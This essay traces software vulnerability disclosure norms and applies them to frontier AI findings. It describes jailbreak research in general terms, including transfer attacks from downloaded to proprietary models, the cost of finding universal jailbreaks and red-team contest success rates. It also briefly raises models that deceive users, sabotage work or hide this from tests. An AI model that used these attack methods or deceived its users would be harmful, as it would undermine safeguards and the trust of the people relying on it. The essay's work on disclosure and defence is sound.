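# Hacker disclosure norms and the release of frontier AI risk findings

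## How hackers came to agree on disclosing vulnerabilities

Vulnerability disclosure means telling other people about security weaknesses in software. The people who find these weaknesses often have no connection to the company that wrote the program. They are students, consultants, system administrators and hobbyists, and they call themselves hackers or security researchers. Over about thirty years, they and the software companies developed norms, most of which never became law, for who hears first, how long everyone else waits, and what the finder gets in return.

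Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, now face a similar problem. Outsiders keep discovering that a model will help with something harmful or can do something dangerous, and somebody has to decide who learns of it and when. The disclosure norms of computer security are the obvious ones to borrow. Whether they suit AI depends largely on how they arose and why people follow them.

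A vulnerability is a weakness in software that lets someone do what its owner meant to prevent, such as logging in with a blank password. An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A patch is a repair, which normally comes from the vendor, meaning the software's maker. The security consultant Adam Shostack gave a simple example in the almanack for the 2024 DEF CON hacker convention. Suppose someone finds a vulnerability in Microsoft's Windows Server. Publishing all the details immediately is full disclosure, and it puts every company that runs Windows Server at slightly greater risk. Telling Microsoft first, and the public only after a fix or an agreed time, is coordinated disclosure. The period before the public is told is called an embargo.

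AI has added a vocabulary of its own.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk finding | Evidence that people can misuse a model, or that it has a dangerous capability or behaves unsafely | A tester shows that a model will write working malware |
| Flaw | Model behaviour outside the stated intent and scope of its design, whether or not anyone attacked it | A homework tutor hands out drug dosages |
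| Red teaming | Testing a system by acting as its adversary; for AI models, often any probing for unwanted output | Staff try to coax insults out of a chatbot before launch |
| Safeguard | Any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help | A second program screens requests and blocks one about poisons |
| Jailbreak | A way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards | A user rewords a request that the model refused, and gets an answer |
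| Universal jailbreak | A jailbreak that works across a wide range of harmful requests | The same trick works for poisons, fraud and burglary |
| Uplift | How far a model takes an attacker beyond what other available tools already allow | A novice with the model manages a step that defeats a novice with a search engine |
| Information hazard | A risk that arises from the spread of true information | An accurate guide to a common lock helps burglars |
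| Open-weight model | A model whose parameters anyone can download, so that its developer cannot recall or patch every copy | A firm posts a model online and thousands of people keep it |
| Clearinghouse | A third party that takes in reports, grades them, passes them to everyone affected and coordinates publication | One office warns five developers about a jailbreak that works on all five |

People still use "flaw" in different ways. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common reporting form, defines it broadly as any conditions that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on an AI system's safety, its security or its other effects that are considered bad.

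### From the Morris worm to Bugtraq

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread between computers through known vulnerabilities and weak passwords (Duo, *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*). The worm hit about 6,000 computers (Claims Journal, 2015) when the internet connected only about 60,000 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, *1988 Morris Worm*). William Scherlis and Stephen Squires of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent 72 hours answering queries and coordinating the response at Berkeley and MIT. Neither wanted to do it again, so Scherlis proposed a standing team. Within two weeks of the outbreak, DARPA agreed to set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, whose coordination centre is known as CERT/CC.

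DARPA (1988) said it chose this design because computers and networks were too varied for any single organisation to keep all the expertise in-house, so solutions had to come from an organised community of experts. CERT's job was to put those experts in touch with each other, with affected users and with the authorities, and to serve as a focal point for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. The announcement gave it no power to make vendors repair anything.

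Much of the early discussion was private. On Zardoz, an invitation-only mailing list that began in 1989, some members would only hint at what they had found, and others complained that hints were useless. CERT's own advisories were vague too. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list open to anyone, where people could post vulnerabilities they had found without waiting for an intermediary to trim the details. According to Matt Goerzen and Gabriella Coleman, in *From subversives to CEOs*, the first archived post discussed a recent CERT advisory, and the first reply thanked the poster for leaving out the "legal noise". Bugtraq became the main meeting place of the full disclosure movement, and people wrote in from NASA addresses as well as from hacker domains.

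The case for full disclosure rested on how vendors behaved. In a 2007 essay praising the practice, the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote that when researchers first sent details privately, companies ignored them or threatened to sue. Researchers then announced that a vulnerability existed but withheld the details, and companies called it theoretical. Companies released patches only once researchers published everything. Schneier attributed this to economic incentives, arguing that a vulnerability mostly harms users, so the vendor treats it as a public relations problem, which publication makes worse.

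Schneier was a partisan, but his complaint was common. USENIX's *A Note on Security Disclosures* (2000), in a magazine for system administrators, described vendors' track record with reported bugs as "notoriously bad". Microsoft is the best-documented case. In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool that let anyone with administrator access extract the scrambled passwords from Windows NT, and Microsoft denied that this was a security problem. Hackers campaigned against Microsoft for years, and one group released a program that gave an attacker control of a Windows machine with little effort. By 2002 Bill Gates had declared security the company's highest priority, and Microsoft was hiring some of its critics. Goerzen and Coleman give the campaign a good share of the credit, but they rely partly on interviews with the people who waged it, who may have overstated its effect.

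In *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Jeremy Rauch (1999), a founder of the company that ran Bugtraq, argued that secrecy did little good. He wrote that the honest finder of a flaw is often not the first, since attackers may have had the same exploit for months, and that details tend to come out before the patch anyway. Open discussion also taught programmers to avoid whole classes of mistake. Rauch conceded that a published exploit could do major damage, but answered that nobody can tell what would have happened without publication. That is true, but it also means nobody can show that publication did less harm than secrecy would have.

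In July 2000 the security expert Marcus Ranum, a critic of full disclosure, told Black Hat, a professional security conference, that the practice was creating "armies of script kiddies", people who run attack tools they could not have written. Scott Culp of Microsoft called it "information anarchy" in 2001, and *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (Schneier, 2001) immediately attacked the phrase. The critics' strongest evidence came from David Litchfield, a researcher who had published exploit code himself. He demonstrated an exploit for Microsoft's database server at Black Hat in 2002, and later realised that whoever wrote the Slammer worm might have used his sample code as a template. Slammer reached 75,000 machines within minutes. Litchfield came to think that publishing such code sometimes does more harm than good.

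### The compromise

By then practice had already drifted from both doctrines. Bugtraq encouraged its posters to notify vendors first, and many did, but there was no agreement on how much notice was fair. In June 2000 a hacker using the name rain forest puppy (2000) complained in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* about vendors who said "we were never given a chance" or invoked an unwritten notice period, and responded with a written policy. Its terms, reproduced in the documentation of the open-source software project ILIAS, allow the finder to publish if the maintainer goes more than five working days without any communication. A maintainer who stays in contact and gives feasible reasons for a delay can expect more time, and should credit the finder in return. Rain forest puppy claimed no authority, writing, "Everyone can obviously do whatever they feel like."

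A few months later, CERT moved in the opposite direction, towards more disclosure. Robert Lemos (2000) reported in *CERT to disclose software flaws* that CERT would make vulnerabilities public within 45 days, still without exploit code, and would name the finder. Shawn Hernan, who led CERT's vulnerability handling, saw the field moving towards the middle and said that CERT hoped to build an "ethos". That same week, a Bulgarian researcher, Georgi Guninski, disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's browser after giving the company 24 hours' notice.

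Vulnerability details shared in confidence can leak. CERT used to send advance copies of its advisories to a select group of vendors, and an anonymous poster put three of them on a public mailing list, as eWeek's *CERT, Feds Consider New Reporting Process* described. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a serious weakness in the system that translates website names into network addresses. Sixteen people met in secret to plan the repair, and several vendors released patches on the same day. The details leaked onto a blog about two weeks later. When a vulnerability affects more products, more people have to keep it secret, so embargoes are most likely to fail for the vulnerabilities where secrecy matters most.

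For some years the compromise was called "responsible disclosure". Microsoft dropped the word "responsible" in 2010, and CERT/CC advocates doing the same. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* explains that the word doesn't settle disputes, because vendors call it irresponsible to publish without a patch and finders call it irresponsible to be slow with the patch.

### Standards, names and scores

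The international standards bodies ISO and IEC then wrote the compromise into two standards. ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014, covers how a vendor should receive reports and publish remedies. ISO/IEC 30111, from 2013, covers how the vendor should investigate a report and repair the product between those two steps. The current edition of the disclosure standard, ISO/IEC (2018), is for vendors who "choose" to practise disclosure.

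Some governments have gone further, and *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) lists several examples: US civilian agencies must have disclosure policies, the US Food and Drug Administration has written disclosure into its guidance for medical devices, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act obliges software manufacturers to run a disclosure process. These duties fall on organisations that make or operate systems, and do not oblige the person who finds a vulnerability to wait before publishing it.

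People coordinating a disclosure also need to know that they are discussing the same vulnerability. In 1999 MITRE, a non-profit that does technical work for the US government, created Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each vulnerability one identifier. CVE-2019-20634, for instance, refers to a weakness in a Proofpoint email filter. Other organisations can issue identifiers within their own areas, as the Apache Software Foundation does for its projects, and MITRE handles disputes. A separate scheme, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates severity from 0 to 10, which helps administrators decide which patches to install first. MITRE counts something as a vulnerability only if exploiting it harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Cattell and Ghosh point out that many serious reports of bias in AI systems fall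 outside that definition.

### Payment

A bug bounty is a standing offer of payment for reported vulnerabilities. A shop, for example, might promise $500 to anyone who shows it a way into customers' accounts. The browser company Netscape ran the first well-known bounty in 1995. Goerzen and Coleman connect the early bounties with full disclosure, since companies under public attack wanted to hear about their vulnerabilities before they were posted on Bugtraq.

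Two intermediaries, iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative, then began paying finders and passing their reports to vendors. The journalist Brian Krebs (2010), in *Firm to Release Database & Web Server 0days*, credited the two with 62 of the roughly 175 vulnerabilities that Microsoft fixed in 2009. Finders also had other customers. In a 2007 paper, the researcher Charlie Miller described selling an exploit for $50,000, and by 2012 a broker was quoting $100,000 to $250,000 for ways into an iPhone, with government agencies among the buyers. Buyers who want to use an exploit have a strong reason to want the vulnerability to stay unfixed. At a conference in 2009, Miller and two colleagues announced "No More Free Bugs" to tell vendors that free labour was over, and bounties look in part like the vendors' response.

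Paying hackers for their findings does not ensure that vendors receive them. In 2012, Google withdrew its sponsorship of the hacking contest Pwn2Own after learning that entrants could compete without first disclosing their vulnerabilities to the vendors. Google set up its own contest instead.

### DEF CON and Black Hat

Jeff Moss founded DEF CON more than thirty years ago, and it now draws tens of thousands of people to Las Vegas every summer. Much of it happens in "villages", rooms with their own programme on a single subject such as cars or medical devices. In the Voting Machine Hacking Village, visitors probe election equipment themselves. In 2024 one vendor brought a proposed mobile voting system, and participants found critical vulnerabilities in it during the event.

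Black Hat, which Moss also founded, meets in the same city as DEF CON at about the same time. It is the commercial event of the two, with briefings for people whose employers work in or buy security. The hacker Jason Haddix, in HackerOne's *Hacker AFK*, remembered it as a more "Suit" venue. The two crowds overlap, and vendors have long used the week to meet their critics. In 1997 a Microsoft architect interrupted a Black Hat talk to dispute a point about encryption. Before DEF CON opened that year, Microsoft staff took three of the company's loudest critics to dinner, which left one encouraged and another furious.

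A talk at either event has an audience and a fixed date. Shostack wrote that DEF CON speakers routinely contact the affected companies well before their talks, and that most companies take the warning well.

### The law

A few organizations respond to disclosure with legal action or threats. Cisco took legal action against Black Hat and the researcher Mike Lynn in 2005 over a talk about its routers. In 2008 a court order stopped three MIT students from presenting weaknesses in Boston's subway tickets at DEF CON, but their slides became public anyway because the transit authority had attached them to its complaint. As recently as 2024, the lock maker Digilock sent a cease-and-desist demand the day before a DEF CON talk it had known about for months. It later retracted the demand.

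Researchers risked criminal prosecution as well as civil action. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main US statute against computer crime, punishes unauthorised access, and much honest research looks like that. In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research, which excludes finding vulnerabilities in order to extort the owners of the systems. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security weakness, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to make that class of systems or its users safer.

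That policy is a partial safe harbour (a promise not to sue, prosecute or ban people who do research in good faith). The law professor Orin Kerr told Krebs (2022) that a defendant could not get a charge dismissed by pointing to the policy, and that he could not think of a past case in which it would have made a substantive difference. Companies can still sue, and EFF's *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) noted that state anti-hacking laws, some of them broader than the federal one, still apply. It is also unclear how far the policy covers AI research, as Ilona Cohen of the bounty platform HackerOne said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*.

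### Why anyone complies

So the law plays a fairly small part. People mostly keep to coordinated disclosure because they expect others to, because their reputations depend on it, because finders can publish, and because there is money in it. This informal governance is stronger in some places than in others.

Expectations about disclosure are most widely shared among people who have been through the process before. In traditional computing, according to CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide*, most vendors and researchers now routinely allow some time for repairs. Vendors new to the process are often surprised to hear from a stranger, and go through something like the stages of grief.

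Researchers can gain a reputation through restraint or by being first. Krebs observed that some of the most trusted researchers earned their standing through restraint, while SecurityFocus' *It's Time to Be Responsible* complained that many researchers cared more about the glory of being first than about the consequences.

Schneier thought coordinated disclosure was a good idea only as long as full disclosure remained possible, because without that threat vendors have little reason to hurry. Tavis Ormandy, a Google researcher who published a Microsoft vulnerability on his own behalf, said in eWeek's *Vulnerability Research* that without a working exploit, "I would have been ignored". But carrying out that threat can hurt bystanders. Shostack described a researcher who found a large insurer's website displaying full social security numbers. The researcher told the insurer and the state regulator,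 but months later the problems remained. Going to the press might force a repair, but it might also draw many attackers to the site first.

Payment gives someone who finds a vulnerability a reason to report it to the vendor without any threat. This works as long as the vendor wants to know about the vulnerability and no rival buyer offers much more.

This arrangement, like any institution that handles dangerous findings, can be judged by whether it gets findings to those who can act, keeps them from those who would do harm, and binds people who disagree. Software disclosure does reasonably well at getting findings to vendors, at least those with someone ready to read the report. Its record on secrecy is patchy, as the leaked embargoes show. It is weak at binding dissenters, since Guninski could give Microsoft a day and a seller could go to a broker instead.

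The system has survived that weakness largely because vendors can patch their products. Publishing early exposes users for a while, but the published details lose most of their value to attackers as users install the fix. Shostack was unsure that the same reasoning applies to AI. He noted that for many uses of AI, the only organisation with a problem is the one running the system, and the case for telling it first may be different.

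## Working out whether an AI finding can be fixed

Coordinated disclosure makes sense when four conditions hold. First, someone can fix the problem. Second, the fix reaches most users before attackers learn the details. Third, the details are largely harmless once most users have the fix; otherwise, an embargo only postpones the damage. Fourth, other people can check the claim, so that a vendor can tell real reports from mistaken ones and a finder can respond if the vendor flatly denies the problem.

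The Windows Server vulnerability in Shostack's example meets all four conditions. It meets the last because anyone with an unpatched copy can confirm that the vulnerability existed. Some AI risk findings are almost identical to this case, but others meet hardly any of the conditions.

### Five kinds of finding

AI products are partly ordinary software and have ordinary bugs. Cattell and Ghosh list CVE entries for NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch, code libraries used across much of the field, and would leave such reports to the existing system. That system can also handle slightly more unusual cases. The Proofpoint email filter in CVE-2019-20634 revealed its exact scores, which made the model behind it easier to copy, and Proofpoint fixed this by revealing less. Google pays for reports of bugs in its AI products. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*,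 the top reward goes to attacks that alter a victim's account or data, while jailbreaks and "alignment issues" earn nothing. The fault may also lie outside the model. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) complain that testers concentrate on models and neglect the systems around them, where the repair may have to happen.

A jailbreak of a hosted model is the next easiest case to fix. The model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can protect every user at once by putting a new filter in front of it. With Windows Server, owners have to install Microsoft's patch themselves. People disagree about how long a jailbreak filter stays effective.

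The same jailbreak on an open-weight model is much harder to deal with. The developer can release a safer version, but someone who wants the harmful answers will keep an old copy and run it on a computer they control. Timm, Struppek and colleagues note in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that attackers can interfere directly with how an open-weight model runs, whereas the company behind a hosted model can add layers of defence beyond the model's own training. An embargo might still give companies that host the open model time to add their own filters, but it does nothing about private copies.

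Suppose a trial shows that a model gives people real help towards making a biological weapon. That help comes from the biology knowledge in the model rather than a bug in the code, so the developer can only restrict who gets that knowledge. Such restrictions can also affect harmless users. When users of Claude Fable 5, a model from the developer Anthropic, asked about biology, its safeguards often switched them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retuning that cut these switches by about 85%, with the largest reduction for everyday questions such as what a lab result means. The earlier safeguards had evidently been restricting many harmless people.

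The details of an uplift finding stay dangerous after the developer has acted. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) observes that some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against, so there may be no defence to match the knowledge of how to make a pathogen. An uplift finding is also awkward to check, because uplift is a comparison. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude harmful uses that other tools already allow, so somebody has to establish what those tools can do. For biology, that takes specialists working under controlled conditions.

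Evidence that a model deceives its users or sabotages their work is different, because there may be no attacker. Keeping the finding secret withholds little from criminals, and it leaves people who rely on the model unaware that they should check its output. The developer can retrain the model, but tests may not distinguish a model that has stopped deceiving people from one that has become better at hiding it. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mostly about deliberate misuse, though they suggest in an appendix that their reasoning also covers unintended harm, with careless users in place of attackers. Many findings of deception or sabotage also begin inside laboratories and may stay there.

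| Finding | Can someone fix it? | Does the fix arrive in time? | Are the details harmless afterwards? | Can others check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug in an AI product | Yes | Usually, and at once on a hosted service | Largely | Yes, until the repair |
| Jailbreak of a hosted model | Yes, one technique or class at a time, at some cost to legitimate users | Yes for the developer that gets the report; others may lag | Partly: the exact wording goes stale, but the idea may not | Yes, with repeated trials |
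| The same jailbreak on an open-weight model | Only in new versions | Not for copies people already have | No | Yes, for as long as anyone keeps a copy |
| Real uplift towards a biological weapon | Only by restricting access | Yes if the model is hosted, no if people can download it | No | Only by a few specialists |
| Deception or sabotage by a model | Perhaps, by retraining | Users are exposed in the meantime, with or without an attacker | Mostly | With difficulty, since the behaviour may be rare or well hidden |

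### Why one bad output proves little

A blank-password vulnerability lets anyone in every time, but a language model chooses its words partly by chance, so it can refuse a request once and answer the same request later. Brown and Jaycox (2024) wrote in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that when Google's staff can't reproduce a report, they may be making a mistake, the report may be wrong, or the failure may happen about once in a hundred tries.

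A rare failure can take many tries to reproduce. If it has a 1% chance of appearing on each independent try, someone who tries 100 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it, and it takes about 300 tries to bring that down to 5%. The tries also have to be on the right model, because closely related models can behave differently and the developer may have updated the model since the finder saw it fail. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the version and the access channel to repair anything, yet most reporting forms ask only for the model's name.

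A failure that anyone can reproduce may still not be worth reporting. Cattell and Ghosh point out that people expect these models to make mistakes. One spam message in an inbox is insignificant, and even thousands may call only for more training data, but a simple way to get any message past the filter is worth reporting. They separate one-off errors, which fall within a model's normal error rate, from systematic ones. A standard classroom example of a systematic error, possibly invented, is a model that learned to tell British tanks from Russian ones by the colour of the sky, because the two sets of photographs were taken in different weather. A single error can also be serious enough to report, as when Google's image software labelled a Black person as a gorilla.

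Serious testers therefore report how often an attack works. Timm and colleagues, most of them at the safety non-profit FAR.AI, counted a jailbreak as universal only if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. AI graders judged the answers, and the team checked 600 of those judgements against human ones. The graders wrongly called 2.3% of failed attempts successful but missed 23.6% of real successes, so the published counts are probably too low.

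Cattell and Ghosh have proposed handling such findings through a procedure they call coordinated flaw disclosure. The developer first publishes a model card, a document that describes the whole system, including its filters. The card states the system's intent, with measurable targets where possible. For a malware detector, the targets might be to flag at most one harmless file in a thousand and to miss at most one malicious file in ten. The card also states the scope, which excludes known weaknesses that the developer will not or cannot fix within a year.

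A finder then submits sample inputs and the outputs that the model should not have produced. The developer checks that the samples support the report and decides whether they violate the card. It may reject the report, arguing that the samples are unrepresentative, but the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which can ask for the developer's own data and keep it confidential if necessary. After a developer accepts a flaw, software re-runs the samples periodically, because the flaw may return in a later version of the model.

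This would turn many disputes about single outputs into the answerable question of whether the product meets its stated targets. But developers write the model cards, so a company that declares jailbreaks out of scope would not have to answer for them. Cattell and Ghosh also concede that cards follow no common standard and that many models have no public card. The procedure works better for bias complaints, whose evidence can be stored and re-run without harm, than for weapons-related jailbreaks. Samples from those jailbreaks are themselves an information hazard, and a panel review exposes more people to them.

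### Why a jailbreak may work on several models

Jailbreaks often work on models from more than one company. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers two techniques that each got past the safeguards of several services. This is partly because developers build their models in much the same way. Cattell and Ghosh describe a class of design failures that all models of a similar type share and that better training data does not remove. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) explains that attackers can exploit this by developing a jailbreak on a model they have downloaded and then using it on a proprietary one.

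In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested jailbreaks built from 67 techniques, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. They combined the techniques at random into 1,000 jailbreaks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random jailbreaks and 385 of the expert's worked. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 and 231 did. Some techniques worked well on both models in every area, while others helped only in some cases. None of the 1,500 jailbreaks was universal against Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

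So transfer is common but not automatic, and some developers seem to have learned to block techniques that circulate publicly. The two clean results still call for some caution. The techniques can combine in more than 100 million ways. If one combination in 10,000 worked, there would be more than 10,000 working combinations, but a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none of them. The team also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which can be the most effective kind against strong safeguards. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

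When an attack transfers between models, telling one developer may protect only that developer's users. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations that receive reports do not pass them on by default. If the finder tells everyone affected, more people have to keep the secret, and the sixteen in Kaminsky's case could not keep it for long. If the finder tells one company, and that company fixes its model and describes the fix, attackers may be able to use the description against the other models.

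### Whether developers can patch jailbreaks

Google's staff have given several reasons for keeping jailbreaks out of its bounty programme. Brown and Jaycox wrote that any model may have "an infinite number of possible jailbreaks" and that it may not be feasible to fully mitigate them. In *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) directed such reports to the feedback buttons inside Google's products, explaining that they feed into "long-term, model-wide safety training". Anthropic likewise concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

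Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google as holding that fixes need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They disagree, arguing that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Gleave runs FAR.AI and co-authored the *Leaderboard*, so he writes as someone who breaks models professionally and wants developers to accept reports.

The research behind that reply is fairly strong. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested defences against six jailbreaking strategies, using as few as one successful example of each. A language model wrote about a thousand imitations per strategy, and the team used these to retrain a classifier, a smaller model that screens requests before the main model answers. Retraining cut the success rate of further attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions that the classifier had never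 seen, it cut the rate by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

But Peng and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, and they chose the altered versions in advance. A determined attacker would try something else after each failed attempt. The method also depends on the developer noticing the jailbreak, which is a good reason to make jailbreaks easy to report.

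Anthropic has since had to do something similar under pressure. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government put export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. By 30 June it had trained a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests to write and debug code more often than before. Anthropic found that several weaker models, some of them from competitors, could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the fix did little to reduce the overall availability of dangerous help.

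A successful fix can be limited to one area. Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, which they tested two weeks later. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 was about as weak as Grok 4.3, or weaker.

Google is probably right about jailbreaks in general, but that is a poor reason to turn away reports of particular ones. Software also has an endless supply of vulnerabilities, and vendors still fix them. A good software patch, though, removes a vulnerability completely and barely affects users, whereas a classifier makes an attack less likely to work and annoys some customers. Published details of a jailbreak also stay more useful after a fix than those of a software vulnerability. Timm and colleagues expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks, so they took the mechanisms from public sources and rebuilt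 them in new forms, which worked several hundred times.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe argued in 2020 that publication does less for security in AI than in software. They were responding to the debate over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages, calling this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Critics also drew on computer security to argue against the company's approach. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that anyone with bad intentions could do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe thought OpenAI and its critics were both borrowing conclusions from a field with unusually good defences. Their argument concerned research that people might misuse, such as code and trained models, so it needs some adjustment before it applies to AI risk findings.

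Shevlane and Dafoe first compare what attackers and defenders would know without publication. Attackers often find software vulnerabilities themselves, so they learn little when one is published. AI research takes rarer skills, and the likely defenders, such as large technology companies, employ many of the people who have them. Attackers therefore learn more from published AI research than defenders do, and publication matters most to people who can apply a result but could not have discovered it. Hostile states have good researchers too, but Shevlane and Dafoe reply that most wrongdoers are not states. They also argue that researchers who expect someone else to publish the same result soon should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow.

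This premise no longer holds up well for jailbreaks of weakly defended models. Timm and colleagues put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Such groups gain little from another published technique for weakly defended models, but they would gain a good deal from one that worked on Fable 5, where the same search found no universal jailbreak.

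The next premise is that defenders need a remedy. Programmers can often patch software within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw. AI misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits instead. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and nobody can patch the habit of recognising people by their voices. Some researchers answered that publishing a model helps others build detectors for its output. But when the makers of Grover, which generates fake news articles, filtered out the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect. Detecting cloned voices would also require monitoring people's calls.

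Shevlane and Dafoe were thinking of defenders who face a technology after it has left its developer's control. Hosted models have since spread, and a developer that runs its own model can refuse harmful requests. The results from *Rapid Response* and Fable 5 suggest that this works tolerably well against a known technique. Shevlane and Dafoe's premise still holds for uplift from a model that people have downloaded.

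A fix also has to reach every affected system. A change to a website takes effect immediately, but some systems have to be fixed one at a time. In 2003 a security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. A developer can fix a hosted AI model for all its users at once, as with a website. Copies of an open-weight model have to be replaced one by one, like the locks, and some of the people who have them do not want them fixed.

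Finally, knowledge of an attack has to be useful for defence, and often it isn't. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a uranium centrifuge, whose design does not help anyone build a better bunker. The same is probably true of the laboratory instructions that a model gives in an uplift trial. But the bare result of the trial can be useful, since a government or a rival developer doesn't need to see the instructions to act on the news that a model gives uplift. Shevlane and Dafoe allow for this when they recommend comparing different degrees of disclosure, from basic results to working tools.

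They tentatively conclude that publication will do net harm to security in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often in AI than in software. They deliberately leave out other benefits of publication, such as holding laboratories to account. That omission matters more for AI risk findings than it did for GPT-2, because a finding is often evidence about how well a particular company has done its job. If Schneier was right that vendors hurry only when someone might publish, silence about a failed safeguard also makes its repair less likely. The argument is a good reason to withhold the details of uplift findings and of jailbreaks that work on open-weight models, but a much weaker reason to hide the fact that a hosted model failed.

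## Testing models in public at DEF CON

AI developers do much of the testing of their models themselves, in private, so they choose both what to test and what counts as a failure. The AI Village, the group of hackers and data scientists behind DEF CON's programme on AI, has tried to open this testing to a crowd. It announced exercises called Generative Red Team for 2023, 2024 and 2025.

AI companies almost prevented the first public test of their models at DEF CON. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, Sven Cattell, who founded the village and co-wrote the proposal for coordinated flaw disclosure, recalled that a few developers showed interest in 2022. They lost interest after ChatGPT came out and people began posting its failures online without warning OpenAI. Cattell was offering to coordinate the disclosure of anything the hackers found. His friends inside the companies understood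 this, but the lawyers and communications staff grouped the hackers with the people who were already making their lives difficult. By the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel. They revived the plan after Austin Carson of SeedAI, a non-profit that promotes access to AI, arranged a trial with community-college students and the White House took an interest.

The final agreement with the developers hid which company had made each model and delayed disclosure until six months after the convention, under a process similar to the one for CVEs. The organisers also wanted everything on locked-down laptops, so that people would be less tempted to break the embargo. CERT's advance advisories had leaked even though only a select group of vendors received them, so the goodwill of a couple of thousand strangers was unlikely to be enough.

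### The 2023 contest

*Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team*, by Cattell, Carson and Chowdhury, describes the event's purpose as enlarging the community of people who know how to evaluate language models. Rumman Chowdhury, co-founder of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, led the design of the challenges. The format was capture-the-flag, a contest in which players earn points for solving set puzzles. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied the eight models.

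Each participant had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops to complete as many of the 21 challenges as possible, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Participants who thought they had completed a challenge submitted the conversation for grading. The three highest scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500.

About 2,500 people were queuing before the doors opened on the first day. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models. They submitted 6,384 attempts, and the graders accepted 2,702. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give the acceptance rate as 45.39%, although 2,702 out of 6,384 is 42%. *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (Axios, 2024) gives a lower rate of 15.5% because it divides the accepted attempts by all conversations, including those that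 people abandoned.

ITPro Today carried success rates for individual challenges from the organisers' transparency report.

| What the participant had to get from the model | Share of submissions that succeeded |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a piece of mathematics | 76% |
| A claim that an invented landmark exists | 61% |
| A hidden credit card number, or administrator rights on a fictitious firm's network | More than half |
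| An invented US law, or a wrong account of a real one | 45% |
| Inconsistent answers caused by overcorrecting for a minority group | 40% |
| A statement that some group of people is less valuable than others | 24% |
| An excuse for a human rights violation, such as forced child labour | 20% |

These rates do not show how often a chatbot would fail an ordinary user, because participants were trying to cause failures, could keep talking until they got one, and submitted only the conversations they thought had worked. The rates also average over very different products. The transparency report's summary, in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), says some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems with extra layers of protection. The data had no company labels, so readers could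 not separate the two kinds of system.

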